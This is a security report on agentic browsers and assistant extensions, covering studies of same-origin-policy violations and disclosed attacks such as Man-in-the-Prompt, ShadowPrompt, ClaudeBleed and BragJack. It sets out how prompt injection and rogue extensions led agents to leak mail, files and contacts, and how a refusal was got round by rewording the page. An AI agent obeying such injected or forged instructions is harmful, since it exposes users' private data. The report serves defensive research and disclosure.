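| Context out | Data from the chat context leaves in an outgoing request | An Instagram message made the agent leak the names of the user's contacts | Persistent XSS |

The classes match older flaws only loosely, because Trail of Bits compares whole attacks and most of them combine several classes. An attack that reads personal data on another site and leaks it combines injection, context in and context out, which correspond closely to the three parts of the lethal trifecta. The trifecta has no counterpart to reverse context in. A user who doesn't realise that the agent has switched accounts may enter sensitive information into an account the attacker controls. This resembles an older flaw called login CSRF,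 in which a malicious site signs a visitor in to the attacker's account.

Trail of Bits calls the leak from another site "functionally identical" to cross-site request forgery (CSRF). The leak is worse in one respect, because the agent reads the site's reply and can pass it to the attacker, who normally can't see the reply in a CSRF attack.

The firm's main recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy to the agent. Once a conversation contained content from one site, the agent could send requests only to that site, and once the conversation contained content from several sites, the agent could send no requests. This would have kept Comet's agent from going from Reddit to Gmail. It would also keep an agent from emailing a summary of an article, so an agent that fully followed the rule could not do many of the tasks people want one for.

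### Seven agentic browsers compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how far seven products let their agents cross between sites. They included Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, although it is an extension, and tested Atlas with and without its agent mode.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested the agents by hand in January and February 2026, using web pages they had made and hosted on two domains. Each page stated which animals an invented person called Alice liked. If one page mentioned cats and another horses, an agent that answered "cats and horses" must have read both. They recorded a behaviour if they saw it at least once. If an agent didn't carry out a request, they repeated it at least three times in fresh conversations.

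Some tests used frames, which let one page display another inside it, as many sites do with advertisements. The user sees a single page, but if the two parts come from different origins, the same-origin policy stops each from reading the other's content.

| Product | Reads frames from another origin | Reads tabs from another origin | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
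| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Asks to switch to agent mode |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet made it possible to get around the same-origin policy. Each could read a frame from another origin and type into a page, so its agent could carry data from one part of the page to another. The remaining products ignored even frames from the page's own origin, which is stricter than the policy requires. Edge was inconsistent, because its agent ignored frames but freely read tabs from different sites, which no other product allowed. Firefox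 gave its agent the least access. When the user pressed a button, the browser put the page's text, without its frames, into a prompt the user could see.

A few abilities increased the risk. Atlas in agent mode and Claude in Chrome could read a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude in Chrome could also run its own scripts in any page, including inside frames from other origins, because Anthropic built it as an extension with access to every site. Some agents mixed up information from different sites in their memory. When asked about Alice near the end of the study, Comet listed animals from pages it had read earlier. A malicious page could use this to plant a false bank telephone number, without prompt injection, that the agent gives out weeks later.

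Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed one full proof of concept, on Atlas in agent mode. They used two domains of their own, with a page on one containing a frame from the other. When they asked for a summary, the agent followed instructions on the page, included the frame's contents in its summary, and entered the summary into a form that sent it to the simulated attacker's server. They also reversed the attack, so that the frame obtained the contents of the page around it. The reversed version is the more realistic threat, since sites with private data usually block other sites from framing them, while many pages contain frames with advertisements. Both versions used a simplified injection and the researchers' own test data.

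All of these attacks depend on an injection succeeding first. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also gave the agents a test page with plain instructions and asked them to do whatever it specified. Atlas in agent mode complied. Claude in Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini refused, and the researchers, who weren't trying to write sophisticated injections, found none that worked on them. The study shows that these three products had the access an attack would need, but not that anyone could carry one out. The researchers also couldn't always tell whether an agent was unable to do something or had declined. The difference matters because a better-written injection may overcome a refusal, but a model that never receives the contents of a frame can't leak them.

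OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. That describes the evidence fairly but doesn't address the study's main point, which is that the same-origin policy in these four products holds only as long as the model doesn't follow instructions in a malicious page's text. An ordinary browser enforces the policy regardless of that text. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what Roesner and Kohlbrenner call thoughtful responses. Their paper lists Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity as not having replied, and the University of Washington later reported that Perplexity had declined the report too.

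The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. The Roesner and Kohlbrenner FAQ of April 2026 instead advises caution, particularly with Claude in Chrome. The table above is a snapshot from early 2026, and Google gave Chrome's agent the ability to type into pages while the study was still under way.

### Measuring violations

In a June 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues measure how often agents carry data across origins. They call the page the data comes from the "source" and the page it ends up in the "sink". A violation occurs when an agent moves data from a source to a sink with a different origin without the user's authorisation. The violation is "proactive" if an attacker caused it by placing an injection in the sink page, and "passive" if it happened without any attack.

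To measure proactive violations, the researchers had an AI model generate imitations of ten kinds of source site, such as banks, mailboxes and pharmacies, and five kinds of sink site, modelled on X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, the agent first did a harmless task involving private information on a source page, then another harmless task, such as posting a comment, on a sink page that contained an injection. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote the exact data specified in the injection, so partial leaks didn't count.

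Wang and colleagues tested three open-source agents, including the agentic browser BrowserOS, 100 times on each of the 50 pairs of source and sink. Running on GPT-5.4, BrowserOS leaked banking data to the imitation Reddit in 27% of runs with handwritten injections, and in 65% after the researchers had another model refine the injections over repeated attempts. On the imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole page and the user's task was to fill in the form, BrowserOS leaked the banking data every time with either kind of injection.

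The researchers had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they completed only three runs per pair. That is too few to say much about any one pair, but Atlas had 99 violations in 150 runs in total, ranging from 12 of 30 on GitHub to 29 of 30 on Google Forms. These figures come from handwritten injections, and refined injections generally worked better than handwritten ones on the open-source agents.

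In all of these runs, the agent's conversation already contained the private data when the agent reached the hostile page. The results therefore don't show how often an agent would follow a page's instructions to open a mailbox, as Comet's agent did in Brave's demonstration.

The passive violations are harder to interpret. In a smaller test on BrowserOS, the user asked the agent to summarise a page and write the summary into a text box on it. The page contained a frame from another origin, and the agent copied the frame's data into the box in every run. When the agent instead visited the source and sink one after the other, with no injection, Wang and colleagues saw no passive violations. Arguably, a user who asks for a summary of everything on a page has also authorised what the agent did. The definition depends on authorisation, which a browser can't determine by comparing origins, so the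 defence that Wang and colleagues propose tracks where data came from and asks the user before the agent writes it into a page from another origin.

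## How can another browser extension take control of an assistant?

A rogue extension, an installed browser add-on that an attacker wrote or took over, can type a request to the assistant in the user's place, or send commands directly to the browser software that normally acts for the model. Extensions can often do this because browsers let them change web pages, and many assistants run inside a web page. Neither method requires the model to mistakenly follow instructions in web content, whereas Brave's attack on Comet worked only because the model followed instructions in a Reddit comment.

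### What an extension is allowed to do

An extension adds a feature to a browser, such as blocking ads or filling in passwords. Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon share much of their extension system because their makers built them on Chromium, an open-source browser project led by Google.

Each extension includes a manifest, a file that lists the extension's parts and the permissions it needs. According to Google's *Permissions*, a developer must declare most of the browser features an extension uses, and some of them trigger a warning that the user has to accept. The manifest also sets whether the extension can access one site, several, or every site the user visits.

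Many extensions have two parts. The content script runs inside a web page, where it can read the text, see what the user types, change what the page displays and click its buttons. The background part runs in a separate process and has the extension's wider powers, such as reading cookies. The two parts send each other messages. In a password manager, for example, the content script might report that the user has opened a login form, and the background part would reply with the password.

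An extension can also accept messages from other extensions and from websites its developer has listed. It must check who sent each message and what that sender is allowed to request. These checks matter for an assistant extension because it can act with its user's authority. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension allowed 'any' other plugin to hijack victims' AI* describes a case, nicknamed ClaudeBleed, in which the extension failed to protect that authority.

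Separating an extension's content script from its background part protects users more from buggy extensions than from malicious ones. When Chromium's developers introduced the system, Chromium Blog's *Security in Depth* (2009) named two main concerns: malicious extensions, such as one that records passwords, and "benign-but-buggy" ones. If a hostile web page exploits a bug in a benign extension's content script, the attacker still has to get past the background part to use that part's powers. In a malicious extension, the attacker controls both parts, so only the limits on the extension's permissions protect the user.

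Some extensions also have permission to block or redirect the browser's network requests, and in some cases to change the responses. Ad blockers need this to stop advertisements from loading. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that deceptive extensions share such abilities with ad blockers, password managers and developer tools. An extension's permissions therefore rarely show whether it is malicious.

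### What the user sees at installation

If an extension requests access to every site, Chrome warns that it can "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit". If it requests access to a single site, the warning includes that site's name. Google's *Declare permissions and warn users*, a guide to an earlier version of the extension system, gives this wording.

Google's *Permissions requested by apps and extensions*, a help page for users, rates access to data on all websites, including bank accounts and Facebook, as a medium alert. It reserves the high alert for software that can access almost anything, including the webcam and personal files. The page says a warning means only that an extension could be dangerous.

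On a news site, "your data" might mean the articles a user reads and their subscription details, but on an assistant's site it includes the user's conversations and the box where they type requests. If the user has connected a mailbox to the assistant, an extension that can type in that box can ask the assistant for the mail. The warning still names only the assistant's site, even though the mail may be on a site that the extension has no permission to open.

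The user may also have accepted the warning long before the assistant existed. An extension with access to a company's website keeps that access when the company adds an assistant to its pages, so the extension can do more with the same permissions.

### Why this is different from text injection

An extension can rewrite a page before the assistant reads it. This is still prompt injection, but the attacker can put text on any page the extension can access, including pages that strangers can't normally edit. The model may recognise the added instructions and ignore them, as it might with malicious instructions in a comment.

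Typing into the assistant's chat box is different, because the text arrives where the user's own requests do. Suppose the extension types a request for a summary of this week's mail. The user could easily have made the same request, and a model that answers it is doing what its developers intended. Training the model to distrust instructions in web pages doesn't help, since this one didn't come from a web page's text. The model could still refuse anything it would refuse from the user, but reading the user's mail is a normal task for an assistant with a connected mailbox.

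An extension may also be able to bypass the model. An assistant relies on ordinary software to open files, take screenshots and press buttons, and that software acts on commands from another part of the product. An extension that can send these commands itself can use the assistant's powers without involving the model. An attack success rate means little for such a flaw, because the software normally accepts the same command every time.

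### Man-in-the-Prompt: the chat page

In 2025 the browser security company LayerX described an attack it called Man-in-the-Prompt. Most chat assistants take the user's request through a text box on an ordinary web page, so an extension that can run a content script on that page can read and write text in the box. LayerX says it tested the attack on all the leading commercial assistants, and it published demonstrations for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

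In the ChatGPT demonstration, the extension opened the site in a background tab, asked a question in the user's session and sent the answer to an outside log. It then deleted the conversation, so the user would not have found it in their chat history.

The Gemini demonstration used the assistant that Google had added to Workspace, its suite of mail, document and calendar services for organisations. It appeared in a side panel within pages such as Gmail, and could search everything the user was allowed to open, including mail, contacts, meeting summaries and files that colleagues had shared. LayerX's extension could query the assistant even when the user had closed the panel. The page didn't check whether a request came from the user or from an extension.

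LayerX's explanation of these attacks assumes that the extension can run scripts in the chat page, which Chrome normally treats as access to the site's data. Its claim that the attacks work for "any browser extension, even without any special permissions" therefore makes more sense if it means that the extension needs no permission beyond that access. This requirement is still easy to meet. LayerX reports that 99% of enterprise users have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten, and it found legitimate extensions in Chrome's store that read and write prompts as their main function.

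Assistants that companies build for their own staff may be more exposed than public ones, and blocking public chatbots does not protect them. LayerX says the developers of these internal assistants often assume that everyone who can reach them is trusted, because they run inside the company's network. But an extension in an employee's browser is inside that network too. Server-side request forgery exploits the same mistake.

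LayerX reported the Gemini attack to Google, but its account doesn't mention a fix. LayerX advises companies to monitor what extensions do inside assistants' pages, since a tool that scores extensions by their permissions would rate its test extension as low risk. LayerX sells browser security, so it stands to gain from this advice, but the reasoning is sound because a helpful prompt manager and a malicious extension may need identical permissions.

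### CVE-2026-0628: Chrome's Gemini panel

The Man-in-the-Prompt attack let an extension use an assistant inside a web page. Unit 42 found a flaw in Gemini Live in Chrome, an assistant that Google put in a side panel of the browser. The flaw gave an extension powers that belong to the browser itself.

Chrome could load the Gemini web application in an ordinary tab or in the side panel. In a tab, Gemini was a website like any other, and extensions with the right permission could alter its traffic by design. In the side panel, the same application had access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone so that it could help with complex tasks. Chrome should have blocked extensions from altering the application there, but it didn't. An extension could therefore insert its own code into the panel, and that code had the same access as Gemini.

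The rule that let extensions alter Gemini's traffic was reasonable while Gemini was only a website. It became dangerous when Chrome added the panel, much as the old code in Tymshare's compiler became dangerous when the compiler was given a new license. The panel's powers were also a form of ambient authority, because they applied to any code that ran there. The flaw did not involve the language model, so making the model more resistant to injection would not have helped.

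Unit 42 showed that an ordinary extension could start the camera and microphone without the user's consent, read files and directories on the computer, take screenshots of any site that used an encrypted connection, and display a phishing page in the panel. A fake login request there would have been especially convincing, because users think of the panel as part of Chrome. The user only had to open Gemini by clicking its button. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini's camera, mic, and file access* (2026) describes the result as a low-privilege extension inheriting the panel's powers. On the alert scale in Google's help page, an extension could go from medium to high without asking the user for anything more.

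Unit 42 reported the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-0628, on 23 October 2025. Google reproduced it and released a fix in early January 2026, which SecurityWeek identifies as Chrome version 143.0.7499.192, or 143.0.7499.193 on some Windows and Mac computers. The details became public in March. Unit 42 rates the flaw as high severity, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA scored it 8.8 out of 10. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells a browser that it says prevents such attacks, but Google also confirmed the flaw.

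### BragJack: the same idea in five products

In March 2026, Gal Weizman publicly described a flaw in Chrome under the name GlicJack. On 16 September, the security company Forever Security disclosed BragJack, in which Weizman, its researcher, extended the idea to four other products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that one of the four was Claude in Chrome, which is itself an extension.

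Forever Security describes each assistant as having a "brain", which is the model on the vendor's servers, and a "body", which is the software in the browser. The body can view the screen and carry out actions, and in some products it can also open files or use the camera. It accepts commands from only one trusted web page, which is Gemini's site for Chrome and Perplexity's site for Comet.

That restriction keeps out commands from other websites, but not from an extension that can change the trusted page, because code the extension puts there sends commands from the trusted page's address. The check established which site a command came from, but the vendor needed to know whose code had sent it. A similar check protects a bank's site against cross-site request forgery (CSRF) because an attacker's page can't put code into the bank's page, but an extension with access to the bank's site can.

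Forever Security's extension needed only two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to alter network traffic. Trent (2026) reports in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that the company calls its technique "Prompt Forcing" because the extension supplies all of the agent's instructions instead of hiding some in a web page. In one demonstration, the agent summarised the user's email and sent the summary out.

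The vendors' fixes are less well documented than the attacks. The table combines The Hacker News' list of abilities and payments with the fixes known from the vendors and Trent.

| Product | What the extension could do | Bounty | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini | Read local files, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone, leak the browser profile | $7,000 | Early January 2026 |
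| Perplexity Comet | Control the agent, read local files, take screenshots, leak the browser profile and browsing history | $7,000 | Trent mentions a bounty but no patch |
| Microsoft Edge | Control the agent | $5,000 | Early July 2026 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | $900 | Trent mentions a bounty but no patch |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | $600 | Trent mentions a bounty but no patch |

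A bounty suggests the vendor accepted the report, but doesn't show that the vendor fixed the flaw. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome have no CVE entries and rest on Forever Security's own account. Users of these three products can't safely assume that an update has protected them.

Microsoft's account of the Edge flaw doesn't match Forever Security's. Microsoft (2026) credits Weizman in its advisory for CVE-2026-55945, scores the flaw 4.2 out of 10 and lists Edge version 150.0.4078.48 as fixed. The advisory describes a timing error that could expose the contents of files if an attacker got the user to tap twice on disguised parts of a form. It mentions neither a rogue extension nor control of the agent. Forever Security lists control of the agent in Edge, but no access to local files. Microsoft may have described the flaw narrowly, or the advisory may cover only part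 of what Weizman reported. Either way, the score of 4.2 is weak evidence about how serious it was that an extension could control Edge's agent.

Accounts also differ on how much the user has to do. The Hacker News says the extension gained access with a single click, but its table lists all of the attacks as needing no click. Unit 42 says that in Chrome, the user only had to open the Gemini panel. The Hacker News describes all five attacks as demonstrations by researchers, not attacks found in real use.

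Forever Security considered Comet the worst case because Perplexity had given its agent such broad powers. A company that makes a browser can address the flaw by stopping extensions from altering the page that sends commands to its assistant, but Anthropic doesn't control Chrome, so it can't exempt its own website from Chrome's rules for extensions. It could instead have Claude in Chrome accept sensitive commands only from its own extension pages, which Chrome keeps other extensions from changing.

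### "The extension could already do that"

A sceptic would say that these attacks don't matter because the user must already have installed a malicious extension and accepted its warnings. An extension that can change pages on a mail site can read the mail there without an assistant.

Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* treats adding a malicious extension as a security bug only if an attacker can do it without direct access to the user's browser profile and without the normal installation process. An extension that installed itself when the user visited a malicious site would qualify, but one that the user installed in the usual way, accepting its permissions, would not.

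Unit 42 acknowledges that researchers often find extension attacks uninteresting for this reason, but argues that this view makes sense only for browsers without AI. An assistant may have access to sites and files that the extension has no permission to use. If the extension takes control of the assistant, it gets more access than the user agreed to, and the browser has failed to enforce its own limits.

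This reply is clearly right about Chrome's Gemini panel. No website permission lets an extension read arbitrary local files or turn on the camera without consent, but the flaw let an extension do both. Google treated the flaw as a vulnerability in Chrome even though the attack began with an installed extension. If Forever Security's account is accurate, the reply is just as strong for Comet, because the extension could read local files there too.

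In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, what an attacker's extension gains by controlling the agent depends on which sites the extension can already access. If it can change only the vendor's trusted page, controlling the agent lets it act on the user's bank or mail site, where it has no permission of its own. If it already has access to every site, it could read the mail and press the buttons itself, so the agent would add little access to websites. The agent would still save the attacker work, since one request in ordinary language can replace code written separately for each site.

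How much an extension gains from Man-in-the-Prompt depends on what it can already access. An extension with access to ChatGPT's site can already read the conversations there, so it gains little by asking ChatGPT about them. But if the user has connected a mailbox or a file store, the same extension can use ChatGPT to get data from services it has no permission to open. With Gemini in Workspace, an extension limited to Gmail could already read the mail, but it could also use the assistant to search the user's documents. An extension with access to all of Google's sites would mainly gain speed. LayerX gives the example of asking for a list of all customers, which the assistant could compile from many messages and files that the extension would otherwise have to collect and sort through itself.

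The objection also overlooks that an attacker may not need an installed extension. Varonis' *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers* warns that cross-site scripting (XSS), which might once have led to a stolen cookie, can now lead to control of the agent. If a browser accepts an assistant's commands from a trusted web page, an XSS flaw in that page could give an attacker much the same access as a rogue extension.

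## What do the repeated repairs to Claude in Chrome show?

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's assistant extension, had a weakness of the kind Varonis describes. Outsiders could give it commands through a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw on a site it trusted. This was the first of three weaknesses in the extension that security researchers made public between March and July 2026. In each case, the extension treated an outsider's request as the user's own. Anthropic's repairs limited who could send these requests and what the requests could contain, but in July the extension still couldn't identify whose script on Claude's website had sent a request.

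The extension accepts requests from Claude's website so that new users can try it out. When a user presses a button on the site, the extension opens its side panel and starts a sample task. It can then work on any site where the user is logged in, just as if the user had typed the task.

### ShadowPrompt: any address under Claude's domain

The first flaw was in the rule for which websites could start a task. Koi, which sells tools for monitoring browser extensions, found that Claude in Chrome accepted tasks from every subdomain of Claude's website. Browsers treat each subdomain, a separate address under the same domain name, as a different origin, so the extension's rule was looser than the same-origin policy. Because the sender could also write the task, anyone who could run a script on one of these subdomains could give Claude any instruction.

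Anthropic used a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated visitors out of a website, from Arkose Labs, which hosted the puzzle's software on a subdomain of Claude's domain. Koi found an old version still online, with an XSS flaw that the current version didn't have. When a user visited a malicious website, the site could load the old puzzle invisibly, run a script inside it and send Claude a task from there, without the user doing anything else. In Koi's demonstration, the attacker gained lasting access to the mail, files and contacts in a Google account.

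The rule, like the license for Tymshare's compiler, allowed more than the job required. Claude's sample tasks needed only one website, but the rule allowed all of its subdomains, including any that Anthropic might add later.

Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic released a version that accepted messages only from the exact address of Claude's main site, which stopped Koi's attack. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because people with older versions of the extension were still exposed through the puzzle. Arkose Labs fixed its part of the flaw on 19 February. These dates come from Koi's own account, in which Koi praises Anthropic's security team for responding quickly.

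The repair made attacks much harder. Before it, any website could attack any of the extension's users, and Koi counted more than three million of them. Afterwards, an attacker needed a way to run a script on Claude's main site.

### ClaudeBleed: the right site, but whose script?

A rogue extension with access to Claude's website can run a script there, and the script's messages have the site's own address. In April 2026, LayerX built an extension that did this and sent Claude instructions through the same sample-task feature that Koi had used. The attack became known as ClaudeBleed.

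LayerX's extension made Claude share a Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email, and take source code from a private GitHub repository. In another test, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address, and deleted the sent message.

Claude was supposed to ask the user before taking sensitive actions. But the extension could send messages as the user, including approvals, and LayerX found that Claude didn't firmly tie an approval to a particular action. Claude still consistently refused some requests, such as sharing an organisation's files with outsiders. LayerX got around this by changing the wording on the page so that the action looked harmless. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told CyberScoop that manipulating what the agent saw was the most sophisticated part of the attack.

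LayerX says its extension needed no permissions, but as with Man-in-the-Prompt, it had to be able to run a script on the assistant's site. The Hacker News also lists this requirement. An extension limited to Claude's site couldn't ordinarily change the wording of a page on Google Drive, and LayerX doesn't explain how its extension did so.

LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that an earlier report already covered the problem and a coming release would remove the part of the extension that accepted these messages. The next release, version 1.0.70 on 6 May, kept that part but added approval prompts in Claude's side panel. Chrome keeps other extensions out of that panel, so a rogue extension could no longer approve its own requests by sending a message.

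According to LayerX, the new prompts didn't appear if the user had chosen "Act without asking", a mode in which Claude works without stopping for approval. LayerX also found a way for its extension to start a session that behaved like this mode even when the user had chosen the default, "Ask before acting".

The evidence for this second weakness is LayerX's own account. CyberScoop repeated it, and Anthropic didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. But Anthropic later told Manifold that the ClaudeBleed report "remains open pending a complete fix", which supports LayerX's broader claim that the May repair was partial.

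### Manifold: a click that no person made

By version 1.0.72, later in May, Anthropic had also stopped scripts on the website from writing their own instructions through the sample-task feature. The scripts could only choose from nine tasks whose wording Anthropic had built into the extension. Three were practice exercises, three used the websites of DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three dealt with the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar.

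The Hacker News rightly calls this "a real improvement". A rogue extension could previously tell Claude to email a private file to a stranger, but now it could only choose from nine requests that it had not written. Some of those requests still read private data or made changes. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* reports that one reads the user's inbox, finds promotional messages and clicks their unsubscribe links, and that another can modify sales leads in Salesforce.

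Sharma found that a script could start any of the nine, because the extension waited for a click on Claude's website but didn't check whether a person had made it. Browsers record whether a click came from the user or a script, so the extension could have rejected scripted clicks. Manifold says this would take one added line of code. The result was the same whether the panel used Claude's Opus, Sonnet or Fable model, since the model had no part in deciding whether the click was real.

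Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode, where the user must approve the task before Claude reads anything. It gave a 9.6 with "Act without asking" switched on, because the task then runs without approval. These are Manifold's own ratings, and the 9.6 seems high for what it demonstrated. Manifold ran a short script by hand on Claude's website and showed that the extension accepted the false click. As The Hacker News describes it, the demonstration didn't show an outsider receiving the user's mail.

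Manifold's second finding was that the side panel could start in a mode that skipped all permission checks, depending on the address used to open it. A red banner warned the user, but only after the session had begun. Outsiders couldn't exploit this remotely, because only the extension could open the panel that way. Manifold worried that a later bug might let outsiders open it too, and that a fake click could then lead Claude to read the user's mail without approval.

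Manifold reported both findings on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both reports. It closed the first because it was already tracking the underlying problem under the ClaudeBleed report. It classed the second as informational, on the grounds that the extension used this mode only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended.

Both reasons are defensible. Companies that pay for vulnerability reports commonly close duplicates, and closing one doesn't mean denying the flaw. On the side panel, Anthropic was right that no outsider had a way in. But only weeks earlier, LayerX had reported starting a session without approvals, so Manifold had reason to ask that the panel always start in the cautious mode. Anthropic may have closed LayerX's route in the meantime, although this isn't in Manifold's findings or LayerX's account.

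Anthropic's handling of the duplicate is harder to defend. Before 9 June, it marked as resolved the internal report that was supposed to cover the false click. On 7 July, Manifold examined version 1.0.80, eight releases after the one it had reported on, and found the relevant code unchanged. The Hacker News then unpacked that version and confirmed both findings, so this part of the evidence doesn't depend on Manifold alone. "Resolved" might have meant that a fix was coming or that Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk, but outsiders couldn't tell which.

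Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) observed that the list of tasks changed which requests could be made, but not who could make them. It advised users to turn off "Act without asking" and remove extensions they didn't fully trust. On computers with sensitive mail or business accounts, it suggested disabling Claude's extension until Anthropic released a fuller fix.

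### Four checks that are easy to confuse

In August 2026, Anthropic took Claude in Chrome out of beta and added a check on what Claude does after it has accepted a task. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a classifier, a program trained to sort inputs into categories, that reviews actions such as opening a new website or typing into a page. The classifier compares each action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match.

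With the classifier, there are four things that the extension might check about a request. The table shows what Anthropic had done about each.

| Check | Question | Anthropic's repair | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site identity | Which website sent the request? | January 2026: accept only Claude's exact site | Other extensions could run scripts on that site |
| Sender identity | Whose script on that site sent it? | None found by July; in May, a limit on what any script could request | A rogue extension's script still passed as Anthropic's |
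| Real user gesture | Did a person click? | May: approval in the side panel, in the default mode | In July, a script's click could still start a task |
| User's intention | Does the action fit what the user wants? | August: a classifier compares actions with the request | The request itself may be false |

The classifier is a sensible defence against instructions hidden in web pages. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to draft replies to some emails, and one of the emails tells Claude to forward the others to an attacker. Forwarding them doesn't match the user's request, so the classifier has a reason to stop it.

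The comparison helps the attacker when the request is false. If a rogue extension starts the task that reads Gmail, opening Gmail matches the request. The classifier may still block an action that looks unsafe in itself, but it can't detect from the request alone that the user didn't make it. This kind of intention check depends on an earlier check to establish who sent the request.

This matters more because the August release also lets Claude act without asking the user when the classifier considers the action safe, unless the user has switched this off. In July, the approval prompt was the safeguard against a scripted click reaching the user's mail. If such a click still works, the classifier might now approve an action that the user would have refused. Anthropic's published tests don't settle this, because they measure attacks hidden in the content that Claude reads.

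A gesture check would have stopped Manifold's script, but it wouldn't stop clickjacking, in which the clicks are real.

Sender identity is the hardest of the four to check from inside a web page. LayerX recommends that Claude's website sign its requests so that the extension can recognise them. But a rogue extension with access to the site can read its pages and run code inside them, so the site would have trouble hiding anything from it, including the means of signing. LayerX also suggests tying each approval to one action and letting it work only once, which doesn't require the site to hide anything if the user gives the approval in the side panel. Anthropic could also avoid the problem by having users start sample tasks in the panel, though this would be slightly less convenient for new users.

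### The position since July

As of 14 July, The Hacker News had found no patch for Manifold's two findings, no CVE entry and no advisory from Anthropic. Later accounts don't make clear whether Anthropic has fixed them. In its August announcement, Anthropic attributed its confidence in the extension to its defences against prompt injection and didn't mention any of the three disclosures.

Borah (2026), who works for a security vendor, wrote in September in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* that ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed were both closed. Koi's retest supports this for ShadowPrompt. For ClaudeBleed, Borah offers no evidence beyond the partial fix that LayerX bypassed, and doesn't mention Manifold. Later that month, Forever Security disclosed BragJack, which it says also worked on Claude in Chrome.

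The repairs narrowed the easiest known attack on Claude in Chrome. In December, it let any website give Claude any instruction. By July, it required an installed extension, which could only choose one of nine tasks. Borah argues that patches close bugs but leave the agent with the same authority, so the next bug is just as dangerous. This is true of what an attacker can do with full control of Claude in Chrome, but it undervalues the repairs.

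A related weakness affected Dispatch, an Anthropic product that lets people send tasks from their phones to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their computers. *ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, November 2026) reports that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary logged-in session on Claude's website. A rogue extension with access to that site could therefore make Claude Desktop run code on the computer, which no website permission allows an extension to do. Weizman's demonstration only opened the Calculator application.

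Dispatch displayed its approval prompts in the web page, where Weizman's extension could click the buttons. In May, Anthropic had moved the equivalent prompts for Claude in Chrome into the protected side panel. Claude hesitated to install the software the extension requested, but the extension could reply as the user and reassure it. Weizman concludes that a logged-in web session "is not, by itself, evidence that the user authorized a command". Barth made much the same criticism of cookies in 2011.

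Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May. It says Anthropic accepted the report as valid five days later but closed it as a duplicate of a problem Anthropic had already found. In October, Anthropic told the researchers that it planned to retire Dispatch by the end of the month. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) found on 6 November that, according to the help page, some existing users could still keep the feature "for now". The researchers said that week that the flaw was still exploitable.

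Weizman says retiring Dispatch won't be enough, because two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, also let the website direct an agent on the user's computer. Forever Security has promised another article on these, but its November account includes no test of either. It also describes but doesn't demonstrate an attack from one computer to another signed in to the same Claude account.

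## What may an assistant do without asking, and do approval prompts protect the user?

Anthropic's fixes to Claude in Chrome relied partly on approval prompts, which other browser agents also use. A prompt can help only if it appears before the harmful step and the user can tell from it what is about to happen. Vendors differ in when their agents ask for approval, and several changed their rules during 2026.

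### Five browser agents compared

OpenAI shut down Atlas on 9 August 2026 and moved its browsing agent into the ChatGPT desktop app, a plan that Stan (2026) described in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*. ChatGPT can now browse in the user's own Chrome through an extension, in a browser built into the desktop app, or in a "cloud browser" on a remote computer. The table covers the extension because, like the other four products, it works in the user's logged-in browser.

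Its entries come mainly from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, Perplexity's *Managing Comet Assistant permissions* and OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*. The last uses an earlier name for the ChatGPT extension. The steps for Comet are as The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* described them in late 2025.

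| Product | Access to websites | Steps that need the user | Passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | An automatic check reviews each action by default; Claude asks before opening financial sites | Granting authorisations, entering sensitive information, deleting permanently, changing permissions | 1Password can fill them in without showing them to Claude |
| Gemini in Chrome | The user approves a plan and Gemini picks the sites; it asks before opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data | Sending messages, submitting forms, changing data, scheduling events | Google Password Manager can sign in, with permission, without showing them to Gemini |
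| Copilot in Edge | Popular sites without asking, others with approval | Buying, booking, sending email, deleting calendar events | No access to saved passwords |
| Perplexity Comet | The user can set a domain to full control, read only or no access | Logging in, buying | In the operating system's vault |
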